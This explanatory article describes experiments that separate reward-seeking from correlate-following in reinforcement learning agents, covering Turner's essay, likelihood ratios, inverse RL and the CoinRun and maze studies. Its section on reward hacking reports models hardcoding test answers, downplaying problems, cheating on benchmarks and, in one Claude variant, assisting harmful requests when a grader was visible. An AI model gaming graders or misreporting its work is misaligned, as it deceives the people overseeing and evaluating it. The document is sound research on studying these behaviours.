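# Experimental designs that separate reward-seeking from correlate-following in reinforcement learning agents

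## Reward, its correlates, and the two hypotheses

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, and a program or a person scores the result with a number called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent to make actions that led to high reward more likely. Engineers use this method to train game-playing programs, robots and large language models.

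An agent that earns high reward in training may have learned to choose its actions for the sake of reward, or it may have learned to pursue something that was only correlated with reward during training, such as a place, an object or a partner to follow. The two kinds of agent behave alike in training but can behave very differently afterwards, so researchers have had to design experiments to tell them apart.

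### How reward changes an agent

Training changes the agent's policy, a network that maps what the agent observes to what it does. In a video game, the observation is the picture on the screen and the action is a button press. As *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) explains, a language model's policy is its probability distribution over the next token (a word or part of one), and a complete response is a long series of token choices.

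An episode is a group of actions, usually one attempt at a level or one response to a prompt. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines it more precisely as the set of actions that share a reward. If a model does some work and then receives a separate score for admitting its mistakes, the work and the admission are two episodes, even though they are in one transcript.

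The policy's behaviour depends on its weights, a long list of numbers written θ. Training looks for weights that raise the expected reward,

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ],

where x is the task and y is what the policy did with it. Language models mostly learn through policy-gradient methods; *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) lists PPO, RLOO and GRPO as examples. In its simplest form such a method lets the policy act, collects the reward, and updates the weights like this:

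θ ← θ + η · r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x; θ)

The last factor is the direction to move the weights to make the policy π more likely to do y again given x. The learning rate η sets the overall scale of the steps. Reward appears only as a multiplier, so a large reward produces a large step towards repeating y and a reward of zero produces no step. When rewards arrive at several points in an episode, the algorithm multiplies each action's step by the return from that action onward, G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1 so that later rewards count for less.

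This procedure does not itself include r in the policy's observations. In many setups, the reward goes from the environment only to the training algorithm. The game-playing network receives the level as input but not the reward, and the language model finishes its answer before the score is used to update its weights. After training, the weights stay fixed and there may be no reward at all. Other setups include a reward indicator, which is anything the agent can observe that shows what reward it has received or would receive, such as a number, a light or a field of text. Experimenters can also feed reward back to the agent within an episode while its weights stay fixed.

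### Three rules that earn the same

Suppose a level is a corridor. The agent starts at the left, a coin always lies at the right-hand end, and touching the coin pays 1. Three different rules solve it:

- **Seek reward:** touching the coin pays, and the coin is on the right, so walk right. Reward: 1.
- **Get the coin:** the coin is on the right, so walk right. Reward: 1.
- **Go right:** walk right. Reward: 1.

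J(θ) depends on the weights only through what the policy does in the training levels, so it has the same value for all three. More training on the same corridor adds no information favouring one of them. The rule the network learns must therefore depend on other things, such as its starting weights and how easily it learns "right" compared with "coin". In a real game of this kind, researchers trained agents that ran right and ignored the coin.

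*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a small simulation to show that training can make a trait more common even when the trait has no effect on reward. The simulation trained a tabular policy whose reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action. Training made the trait more common when it correlated positively with quality and rarer when it correlated negatively, although the reward function was the same in both cases.

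### The two hypotheses

A correlate is a feature of the training environment that occurred together with reward but was not itself reward, such as the right-hand end of the corridor. The intended goal is the outcome the designers meant to reward, which here is collecting the coin.

Under the *reward-seeking* hypothesis, the agent chooses actions because of the reward it expects them to bring, so its behaviour changes when those expectations change, even if every place and object stays where it was. Under the *correlate-following* hypothesis, the agent pursues the correlate wherever it moves, even if it no longer brings reward.

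An agent that pursues the coin itself fits neither description well. It does what its designers hoped, but not for the sake of reward, so it would presumably still fetch coins that gave none. Showing that an agent does not go right regardless of where the coin is, therefore, is not evidence that it seeks reward. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when an agent competently pursues a goal other than the rewarded one in a new setting.

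Correlates come in several kinds, and an agent may latch on to any of them:

- **A place**, like the end of the corridor. Following it requires no recognition of what lies there.
- **An object.** If the rewarded thing was the only red thing in training, the agent may head for red things.
- **An instrumental item**, one that helped to obtain reward, such as a key that opens a rewarded chest. The agent may go on gathering keys after it has run out of chests.
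- **Another agent** whose route used to lead to reward. A follower may keep behind this partner even when the partner goes wrong.

In the key and partner cases, the correlate was useful in training, so an agent that didn't know anything had changed might reasonably keep relying on it. This makes these two cases harder to interpret than a simple preference for the right-hand side.

Reward-seeking also has several versions, and an agent could show one without the others. In the simplest version, the agent pursues the displayed signal. If a counter on the screen shows reward, the agent does whatever makes the counter rise, whether or not it gets the coin. This version partly overlaps with correlate-following, because the visible counter is itself a correlate of the reward value used in training.

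An agent may instead use reward as evidence about which outcome to pursue. For example, it might try the right-hand end, receive no reward, and then look elsewhere. To do this, it needs some reward feedback and memory within the episode. An agent with neither cannot find out that the old outcome is no longer rewarded.

The remaining version needs no visible reward. The agent acts on a model of the grading process, meaning an internal account of who or what does the scoring and what it looks for. A language model can get such an account from the text it has read, but a small network that has only seen corridors presumably cannot. Redwood Research divides this version further, by whether the model pursues the reward of the whole episode or only the return on its present action. When a single reward arrives at the end, as is standard for language models, both motives lead to the same behaviour.

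### Two definitions of a reward-seeker

The literature has no single definition of reward-seeking, and the two most relevant ones differ on what has to happen inside the agent. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on an online forum for alignment research, Turner (2022) calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without task completion over task completion without reward. A person like this would pass up pizza for the reward that eating pizza normally releases. The definition is purely behavioural, so the agent need not explicitly represent reward or search for ways to get it.

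*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, uses a stricter definition. A model seeks reward to the extent that it has some internal picture of its grader and its beliefs about what that grader rewards guide its behavior. A grader is the process that scores a language model's output in training or testing, and the study extends the term to monitors that watch the model after release. A policy that merely obtains high reward does not qualify. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race. The study does not count this agent as reward-seeking because, although it preferred points to the task, it had no notion of a scoring process. Turner's definition leaves the case more open, since the agent chose points over the task in one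 game and one would want to see it make similar choices reliably elsewhere.

The later definition is looser in other respects. It allows for degrees, and it applies to a model on a stated range of inputs, so a model can be a reward-seeker in coding tasks but not in ordinary chat. It also covers both terminal reward-seeking, where grader approval is the final goal, and instrumental reward-seeking, where the model seeks approval to protect another goal, such as avoiding modification. Højmark and colleagues do not try to separate the two, because in both cases the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what is rewarded. They measure that dependence by changing the beliefs.

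Neither definition suits every experiment. A corridor agent cannot meet the 2026 definition, and the 2022 definition requires a clean choice between reward and task, which few experiments offer. The reward-seeking hypothesis above concerns whether expected reward drives the agent's choice, so it can be tested in both small game agents and language models.

### Does training make reward the goal?

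Turner argues that training a capable agent on reward does not necessarily make it pursue reward, although many people have assumed it does. Reward triggers credit assignment, which traces the computations that led to the reward and strengthens them. For example, someone going out for pizza might think that the shop is close, that they need to take out their wallet at the till, and that the slice is near enough to eat. After the first bite, those thoughts become more likely in similar situations. Reward does not automatically produce a thought *about reward* and then strengthen it. The most direct way to become a reward optimizer is to already be making decisions for the sake of reward, so that updates can strengthen the computations behind those decisions.

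Turner then imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button, triggering an update, whenever the robot puts trash in a can. The updates build up routines for spotting trash and picking it up. Later the robot learns that the button causes the updates. It still has no evident motive to press the button, because its decisions come from routines about trash. It may even have a motive to leave the button alone, since pressing it would reinforce button-pressing and the robot would then clear less trash.

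Training selects for high reward, but Turner argues that this does not imply it will produce agents that aim at high reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that aim at it. Selection for reward also selects equally strongly for everything that always accompanies reward, as in the corridor. Theorems guarantee that certain algorithms converge on the reward-maximizing policy, but they assume exploration that no real agent carries out, and Turner notes that an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

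The claim is narrower than the essay's title, because a note added in 2023 limits it to model-free policy-gradient methods, in which the training algorithm does not plan with a model of the world. It still covers the usual reinforcement learning methods for language models. Turner also expected capable agents to have some weaker, secondary interest in reward, and said that the essay's analysis did not cover the effect of starting from a pretrained language model.

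In the discussion under the essay, alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that if a system has a sophisticated understanding of the world, a policy of choosing whatever it expects to lead to reward will tend to outperform a policy of trying to complete the task, so gradient descent will tend to select it. The size of this advantage depends on how much reward and task completion differ during training. In the corridor they never differ, so the reward-seeker has no advantage. Christiano considered an exact match an extremely strong assumption for real training, with good reason. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* points out that designers often cannot specify exactly what they want and train on a proxy instead. Wherever the proxy differs from the intended goal, a policy that pursues the proxy gets more reward.

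Another commenter, Wei Dai, considered an agent that receives its reward as an explicit input. If the agent is curious, it will notice that this number varies with its behaviour and at some point consider trying to raise it. Even if it decides not to, a slight change in its weights towards trying would increase reward, so training should push the weights that way. Quintin Pope, who had helped develop Turner's ideas, replied that the training algorithm does not look ahead like this, and that no gradient points towards an option the agent never tries. A third commenter, Matthew Gray, disagreed, arguing that if some weight governs how much the agent cares about reward, there will be a gradient on that weight.

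The tabular simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* supports Pope on the narrow point, because a trait that no action displays cannot rise or fall. But an occasional display is enough for training to start changing the trait. Pretrained language models have seen a great deal of text about reward and can reason about it from the start of training. Turner accepted this in 2025 and withdrew an earlier argument that reward-focused thinking would arrive too late in training to become a main goal.

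The replies about model-based learners are more persuasive. An agent that predicts the reward of each possible plan and carries out the best one is seeking reward by construction, and Turner accepts this for AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a reward-maximizer. Jacob Cannell disputed the idea that a clever agent would avoid rewards likely to change its values. Cannell wrote that an agent able to foresee its own future updates could also foresee the reward and would pursue it, other things being equal. Steven Byrnes, who works on brain-like learning algorithms, took a middle position, arguing that after its first few successes an agent might come to want the task, the reward or both, and that it is hard to say in advance which. Byrnes would have written that the agent won't *necessarily* try to maximize reward.

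A model-free algorithm does no planning, but it can still produce a policy that tracks reward. In a task where only the left of two levers gives reward, a simple network that receives no input learns to pull left, and it keeps pulling left if the levers swap after training. The same algorithm can also train a network that has memory and receives its past rewards as input, with the levers swapping often during training. With its weights frozen, this trained network will switch levers after a handful of failures, because it has learned to use reward as evidence of which lever to pull.

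Generality may favour reward-seeking too. *Physics of RL*, a forum post with a toy mathematical model, sorts a language model's attempts at a task into those that reason about reward and those that rely on skills specific to the task. If p is the share of the first sort, the expected reward in one environment is

p · (reward when seeking it) + (1 − p) · (reward from local skill).

Training raises p, the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, when such attempts earn more reward than those relying on local skill. If p starts out tiny, local skill may catch up before reward-seeking spreads. More varied environments favour reward-seeking, provided that reasoning about reward transfers between them and local skills mostly do not. In the simulations, the rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more diverse the environments had to be for it to prevail. The post acknowledges that several of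 its assumptions are unrealistic and that a model could in principle get high reward from a memorised table of good actions.

Turner is still right that training an agent on reward does not guarantee that it will seek reward. The stronger prediction, that reward will not in practice become an agent's main goal, looks less secure for language models than it did in 2022. Much seems to depend on three factors that experimenters can vary: whether the agent could observe reward, how often reward and its correlate diverged in training, and what the agent already knew about graders.

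### Why reward hacking does not settle it

Language models often score well in ways their designers did not intend, which is known as reward hacking, but this does not prove that they seek reward. Turner argued in 2025 that the term covers two things. One is acting on the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the reward function so that it always returns the maximum. The other is finding an unintended solution, such as hard-coding the expected test answers instead of writing the function. Turner thought nearly all the reward hacking observed by then was of the second kind, which a model can do without seeking reward.

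Researchers widely agree that cheating and reward-seeking can occur separately. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that has learned to mark difficult tests as "skip" out of narrow habit, without thinking about a grader. Conversely, a reward-seeker may behave impeccably if it thinks good behaviour will score well. Redwood Research also excludes such rote tricks from its definition. But in *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, it interprets the overall trend differently from Turner. It judges that hardcoding test cases, training on the test set and downplaying problems increasingly look like the product of a motive to perform well in training and evaluation, even if that motive is still somewhat incoherent.

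Turner thinks a model's written reasoning does not offer a short cut for telling the two hypotheses apart. A model that writes that it should do something "to get higher reward" may be using the phrase loosely for doing well, may be repeating a pattern from texts about AI, or may want reward, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues add that a model can act on beliefs about its grader without writing them down, and that its written reasoning often doesn't match its final action. Turner complained in 2025 that there were no experimental data on models that choose actions for reward without tampering with the signal, and the 2026 study was an attempt to supply some.

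Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a case that can be interpreted either way. Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a version of their model Claude on the worst-designed graded tasks they could find, and it became an enthusiastic cheat on benchmarks. When an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot, it still refused, as the normal model did. Yet the researchers could get it to help with such requests by telling it that it would be graded and placing a visible grader in its environment. The model may have been working out what this grader would reward. Or the sight of a grader may have become a correlate that triggered habits learned in graded tasks, regardless of what this grader rewarded. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter would have to keep the grader visible and change what it rewards.

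## When a test can separate the hypotheses

Suppose an experimenter moves the coin and the agent still runs to the old place. This counts against reward-seeking only if a reward-seeker would have acted differently in the same level. Otherwise, the result doesn't help the experimenter tell which hypothesis is true.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability that it gives to the behaviour the experimenter saw. For two hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and some observed behaviour E, the likelihood ratio is

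LR = P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂).

Under the law of likelihood, which *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) credits to the philosopher Ian Hacking, E supports H₁ over H₂ when this ratio is above 1. At 1, E favours neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* points out that the absolute probabilities do not matter. Behaviour that is very unlikely under both hypotheses can still be strong evidence if it is much more likely under one than the other.

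If the episodes are independent of one another under each hypothesis, their probabilities multiply, so the logarithms add:

ln LR = Σ ln [ P(eᵢ | H₁) / P(eᵢ | H₂) ],

where eᵢ is what the agent did in episode i. To update a belief, one multiplies the prior odds of H₁ against H₂ by LR. Two researchers who disagree about how plausible reward-seeking was to begin with can therefore still agree on how far a test should move them.

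More data can help separate two hypotheses only if they assign different probabilities to some possible outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* presents a theorem that, under this condition, a long enough run of experiments will very probably drive the likelihood ratio of a false hypothesis to the true one towards zero. If the two assign the same probability to every outcome, the ratio stays at 1 no matter how many experiments are run.

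### An invented gridworld

In this invented example, an agent moves around a grid of tiles. During training, the reward was always in the same corner. In the test, the reward is on a different tile, which is marked by a light. Each episode ends when the agent reaches either the corner or the lit tile. Over 20 episodes, the agent goes to the corner 16 times and to the lit tile 4 times.

Suppose corner-following predicts the corner with probability 0.9, allowing for the odd slip, and indicator-seeking predicts it with probability 0.1. Each visit to the corner then multiplies the ratio by 9 and each visit to the tile divides it by 9:

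LR = 9¹⁶ / 9⁴ = 9¹² ≈ 280 billion

ln LR = 12 ln 9 ≈ 26.4

With the light off and everything else unchanged, a reward-seeker has only its training to go on, so it still believes that reward lies in the corner and goes there with probability 0.9. Corner-following predicts the same probability. Each episode therefore adds ln 1 = 0 to the log-likelihood ratio, and the likelihood ratio is 1 whether the agent visits the corner in 16 of 20 episodes or in 16,000 of 20,000.

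Even with the light on, 26.4 is easy to overinterpret. It compares corner-following only with indicator-seeking. Against an agent that picks between the two squares at random, the ratio in favor of corner-following is only about 19, or 3 in log terms. The 26.4 figure also assumes that episodes are independent. If a network always responds to the same picture in the same way, 20 identical episodes amount to one observation. Hacking later noted that a given ratio need not mean the same strength of evidence in different applications, which is a reason to be wary of ranking unrelated experiments by their ratios.

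### What the agent believes about reward

Corner-following makes a definite prediction, but reward-seeking makes one only when combined with an assumption about where the agent thinks reward is. Reward-seeking is therefore a composite hypothesis, meaning that it includes several more specific hypotheses, and its likelihood depends on how those are weighted. Some statisticians refuse to calculate likelihoods for composite hypotheses because they find the weights too subjective.

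In the gridworld, the weight that matters is q, the experimenter's probability that a reward-seeking agent would have understood the light. If it understood, it heads for the tile; if not, it heads for the corner. Assume that it either understands in all 20 episodes or in none. After 16 corner visits, the ratio of corner-following to reward-seeking is then

LR = 1 / [ (1 − q) + q / 9¹² ] ≈ 1 / (1 − q).

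With q = 0.9, the ratio is about 10, compared with 280 billion in the simple calculation. Running more episodes will not raise the ratio above 10, because that requires better evidence that the agent understood the light.

The opposite result would be much more robust. If the agent had gone to the lit tile 16 times, the ratio in favour of reward-seeking would be about q · 9¹², which is enormous whether q is 0.9 or 0.1. (One would still have to rule out a simple preference for lit tiles.) So doubt about the agent's beliefs most weakens a null result, in which the agent's behaviour fails to follow the reward.

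This doubt is realistic. Højmark and colleagues note that a reward-seeking language model can be wrong about whether a grader is present or what it rewards, and that the written reasoning of current models suggests such mistakes occur. They set this case aside because any model can misjudge its target. That is reasonable when defining reward-seeking, but anyone interpreting a null result has to consider whether the model made such a mistake.

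### Conditions for a valid test

The ratio can differ from 1 only if a reward-seeker behaves differently from a correlate-follower in the test. For that to happen, the agent and the level must meet four conditions.

The agent must be able to observe or infer where the reward is now. When it can't, both hypotheses predict the old behaviour, as in the gridworld with the light off. A null result then shows that the agent still goes to the old place, but not whether it goes for the place itself or for the reward it expects there.

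The agent must also be able to reach the tile. A reward-seeker that sees the lit tile behind an obstacle it never learned to cross may get stuck, or may sensibly settle for the corner. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines a model as misgeneralizing its goal only if it has the capabilities needed for the intended goal in the test setting. It provisionally counts a model as capable if the model can be tuned to do the task well there quickly, compared with training one from scratch. If a little extra training on the test levels soon gets the agent to the tile, inability is unlikely to explain its earlier failure. If the agent needs nearly as much training as a new one, the null result probably reflects a lack of skill and is weak evidence about the agent's goal.

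Information that reaches an agent's sensors may have no effect on its actions. The game-playing agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) had no recurrent memory and saw one frame at a time, so they could not have remembered a flash of reward once it left the screen. An agent with memory can also fail to use the light as a signal, for instance if the light always shone on the corner in training and the network never had to learn what it meant. In early experiments, Højmark and colleagues taught language models new facts that the models reliably stated when asked but often did not use in a task.

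A null result from such an agent is compatible with either hypothesis, because the agent may seek reward but be unable to use the kind of information about reward that the test offered. This explanation is worth taking seriously when the agent can use other kinds. If no kind of information about reward ever changes what the agent does, calling it a reward-seeker explains nothing.

Finally, each choice must cost the agent something. If the lit tile lies on the only path to the corner, and stepping on it does not end the episode, both kinds of agent will touch both squares. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, make this precise for a true goal and a proxy goal, the proxy being what this section has called the correlate. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for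 the true goal. It is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return on the true goal:

max V(π′) − V(π) > C for some proxy-optimal π,

where V is the expected return under the true goal and the maximum runs over all policies π′. A mouse that always heads for the top-left corner of a maze loses nothing when the cheese is there, and a lot when the cheese is elsewhere.

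The definition requires only that some good route to the corner miss the lit tile. Suppose two equally short routes lead to the corner and only one crosses the tile. The level is distinguishing, but a corner-follower may happen to take the route with the reward and look like a reward-seeker. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore call such levels "possibly" distinguishing. To test for reward-seeking with their definition, an experimenter would take reward as the true goal and would want every good route to the corner to miss the tile.

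Reaching the corner should also take about as much effort as reaching the tile. If the tile is next to the agent and the corner is across the grid, an agent with a mild preference for the corner may still choose the tile. An experimenter could, however, vary the two distances to measure how strongly an agent prefers one to the other. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives the example of an agent in a maze that normally goes to square x, but prefers square y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. If the agent discounts the future by a factor γ per step, choosing y when x is exactly 11 steps away and y exactly 4 means that y is worth at least γ⁷ as much as x, which is about a fifth when γ = 0.8.

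### Checking the test itself

Researchers need some assurance that an experiment would reveal an effect if there were one, as *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* (Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues, 2024) argues for studies of human behaviour. One way to get it is to test the method on a positive control, an agent whose motive the experimenter already knows. Højmark and colleagues trained separate models to please a grader, users or a company's leadership, and confirmed on short programming tasks that their method identified the right party each time. A preliminary version of the method had failed this check.

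In the gridworld, the control could be an agent trained with the light and the reward moving together from tile to tile. If even this agent goes to the corner in the test, something is wrong with the level. If it goes to the tile, the level works, but the agent under study was trained differently and may still not have learned how the light relates to the reward.

Simulation can catch some bad designs before anyone runs them. The experimenter writes each hypothesis as a program, runs both programs in the proposed level and compares their behaviour. *Model Selection in Systems Biology Depends on Experimental Design* measures how useful an experiment is for choosing between two models by the distance between their predicted results, and searches for the conditions that maximise that distance. Skipping this step can waste a lot of work. Valentin and colleagues mention cognitive science models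 that researchers recognised as indistinguishable under certain conditions only after running a large number of experiments.

Simple designs also bias the analysis toward simpler models. *Computational optimization of associative learning experiments* simulated data from rival models of learning and found that, with simple, hand-made designs, the analysis often attributed data from a complex model to a simpler one, because both fitted about equally well and the selection rule penalised complexity. Something similar could easily happen when testing whether an agent seeks reward. "It goes to the corner" is a shorter explanation than "it seeks reward and believes that reward is in the corner". If both predict the same path through a level, an observer who prefers simple explanations will conclude that the agent follows the correlate. That conclusion may be right, but it comes from the observer's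 preference for simplicity rather than from the test.

### Agents and devices

An agent that fails to reach the reward may have been pursuing something else, or it may have simply broken down. To tell which, Langosco and colleagues use a method from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). The method starts from Daniel Dennett's idea that people explain some things by their mechanism and others by treating them as if they had beliefs and desires. Orseau and colleagues turned this idea into a calculation. In their terms, a *device* is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an *agent* is something one describes by the goal it pursues.

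The calculation takes a trajectory τ, the record of what a system observed and did, and asks how probable it is under each kind of description. Since nobody knows which device or which goal might be at work, it averages over many of them:

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), summing over devices d

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summing over objectives R

Here η is the weight that each device or objective has before the observations. Statisticians call such an average a mixture. For p(τ | R), Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent takes a best action for its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and they average over all values of ε to allow for careless agents. With equal prior odds on the two mixtures,

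P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / [ p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ) ].

This compares two composite hypotheses, with the weights stated openly.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving through a small gridworld with four coloured balloons as the possible goals. The devices could react only to the cell in front of them and their own last move. The method classed the triangle as a device when it ran in circles and as an agent when it went straight to the magenta balloon. It also classed the triangle as an agent when it meandered to the blue balloon in 66 steps, though 36 would have been enough. For 100 random moves, the probability that the triangle was an agent was 0.08. "Device" is therefore partly a leftover category for behaviour that none of the listed goals explains well.

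Langosco and colleagues say that a policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and p_agt is higher than p_dev on average. To check the definition, they scripted paths through a 20-by-20 grid rather than training agents. Smaller numbers in the middle columns below mean a better explanation.

| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to the goal, which is in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
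| Shortest path to the usual place, after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random moves from an unfamiliar start, joining a memorised route if the path crosses it | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Shortest path to the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Under this method, the path to the old place looks as goal-directed as the path to the real goal, while the random path looks like a malfunction. The method therefore separates a misdirected policy from a broken one, at least on clean, scripted examples.

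It does not test for reward-seeking. The objectives on the list were all squares: every accessible square of the grid, plus whichever square currently held the goal. Each objective gave 1 for standing on its square and 0 otherwise. None of them was "go wherever reward is". From the same numbers one can calculate a posterior over objectives,

η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) · η(R),

and this can separate "the old square" from "the current goal square". But a reward-seeker that knows where the goal is takes the same path as an agent that wants the goal for its own sake. A reward-seeker that still expects reward in the old place takes the same path as a place-follower.

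Adding "seek reward" to the list of hypotheses would not have helped in this grid, because reaching the goal square always gave reward. "Seek reward" and "reach the goal square" would have given every path the same probability, so observing the agent's path would not have changed the odds between them. To separate them, the experimenter would need levels in which the goal square gives no reward or some other square does.

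Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the method also requires a sensible prior over objectives, which is hard to choose, and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) adds that Orseau and colleagues tested only small gridworlds, and that in Dennett's view there is no observer-independent fact about whether something is a goal-directed agent. Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. An agent that runs right along a corridor is similar, since one can describe it as pressing a button or as wanting to reach the end. The ambiguity hardly matters here, because both descriptions are versions of correlate-following.

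### Unidentifiability

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring from an agent's behaviour which reward function it is pursuing. The basic difficulty is that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Amin and Singh divide this difficulty into two parts.

*Representational* unidentifiability arises when different reward functions express the same incentives. If R gives a reward for each state, then αR + c, with α positive and c constant, leads to the same optimal behaviour as R in every environment. A reward that is the same in every state also falls into this category, because it makes all behaviour optimal and so no experiment can exclude it. *Experimental* unidentifiability arises when two reward functions would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in any the observer has tried.

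Observing the agent in new environments can remove the experimental kind of ambiguity. Amin and Singh prove this for an experimenter who can freely choose where each action leads. The experimenter first offers choices between pairs of states to find the best and the worst. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst, and the experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. The number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the tolerated error. *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that in entropy-regularized problems, which favour some randomness in behaviour, observers can recover the reward up to a constant by watching behaviour in sufficiently different environments or under two discount factors.

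Observing an agent in a single environment can leave much of its reward function undetermined. Amin and Singh simulated agents in 10-by-10 mazes where the best square had a reward of 10, five others had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Even the best of the single-maze methods they tried misjudged the reward of some square by more than 5.

Langosco and colleagues connect this to goal misgeneralization, which can arise when an agent first encounters levels that separate its own goal from the intended one at test time. As in the corridor, the training levels do not determine which goal the agent learns. An observer who later watches the agent in those levels cannot tell which goal it learned, but a well-chosen test level will show this.

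Amin and Singh's guarantee does not carry over directly to reward-seeking, because their reward functions attach values to states. If the states are just squares, the list of candidates has the same gap as the one in the scripted gridworld. Including in the state whether a square currently gives reward closes the gap. The corner with reward and the corner without it are then different states. Corner-following values both equally, while reward-seeking values all squares that currently give reward equally and no others. No change of units turns one of these reward functions into the other, so some environment must separate them.

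Their proof also assumes that the agent acts optimally in each new environment, so it must have already learned how that environment works. A trained network placed in an altered grid may not have learned that the corner no longer gives reward. If it hasn't, it will act as though it were still in the old grid, where both motives lead to the corner.

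## Moving the correlate when the agent cannot see its reward

In the simplest experiment, researchers train an agent with the correlate and the intended goal always together, fix its weights, and then put the two in different places. Langosco and colleagues ran the best-known tests of this kind in 2022 on modified games from Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games with endless computer-generated levels. Their agents saw the game's pixels but not their reward. Each agent typically trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, using the policy-gradient method PPO.

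### The coin and the end of the level

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and nothing else gives any reward. The coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level during training, but was at a random reachable spot in the test levels. In those levels, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

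In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, an earlier report on the same project, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) also tested a CoinRun agent that another team had trained and published. That agent also ran to the end of the level, collecting the coin only when it bumped into it by chance. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory, averaging over ten training runs, and their agent also headed for the end of the level.

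An agent with no interest in coins will still hit some by accident. To measure how many, both teams used an invisible coin as a control, since an agent can't aim for a coin it can't see. Shah and colleagues' agent earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or not, which suggests that it had no interest in the coin. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the visible coin less often than a policy that ignored coins would have, so it may have kept a slight interest. The experiments differed in algorithm, memory and coin placement, any of which could explain the discrepancy.

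A slight interest in the coin would leave the agent's motive unclear. The agent might want to reach the end and, less strongly, to get the coin. Or it might want reward and expect to find it mostly at the end but occasionally at the coin.

### The critic and the wall

"Going to the end" could mean moving right or moving to the wall. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues used the two outputs that PPO trains side by side, the *actor* and the *critic*. The actor chooses the actions. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come, and the training algorithm uses this estimate to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. The critic does not receive reward as an input, but training fits its output to the rewards that followed each frame, so it is the closest thing these agents have to an expectation of reward.

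The team first compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The evidence in the 2021 report was less clear. There, jbkjr and Langosco followed the critic's estimates through a single episode and thought the coin might have affected them, though they changed far more when the agent was about to reach the wall.

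An agent that always went where this critic predicted the most reward would be seeking reward in a literal sense. It would run past the coin to the wall, because the critic predicts the most reward there. Anyone watching it in the ordinary test would take it for an agent whose goal is to reach the end of the level.

To test whether the critic guided the agent, Langosco and colleagues let the agent walk through the end wall. An agent guided by the critic should have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but the agent continued through it all 114 times it got there. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. The actor and the critic had therefore learned different correlates of reward, with the actor moving right and the critic valuing being at the wall.

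This is more informative about reward-seeking than the moved coin, because it compares the agent's actions with an estimate of reward from inside the same network. It rules out an agent that acts on its critic's predictions. However, there was little reason to expect a PPO agent to do that, since, as jbkjr and Langosco point out, it doesn't use the critic's estimate to choose its actions. The actor could in principle have had a separate expectation, such as that reward lies further to the right, which would also have taken it through the wall.

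### The corner of the maze

In a second game, the agent is a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained it with the cheese always in the top-right corner. When they moved the cheese to random places, the mouse still went to the corner.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues later built a similar maze with new code, using the top-left corner as the correlate. They also built one in which the correlate was a dish. The cheese lay on the dish in training, and the test separated the two. Their agents received a grid of true-or-false values instead of a picture, so blurry images could not have confused them. Agents trained on too few levels that separated the cheese from the correlate, or none, did poorly at finding the cheese in such levels. They scored well when the team counted visits to the corner or the dish instead, so it is unlikely that they had simply broken down.

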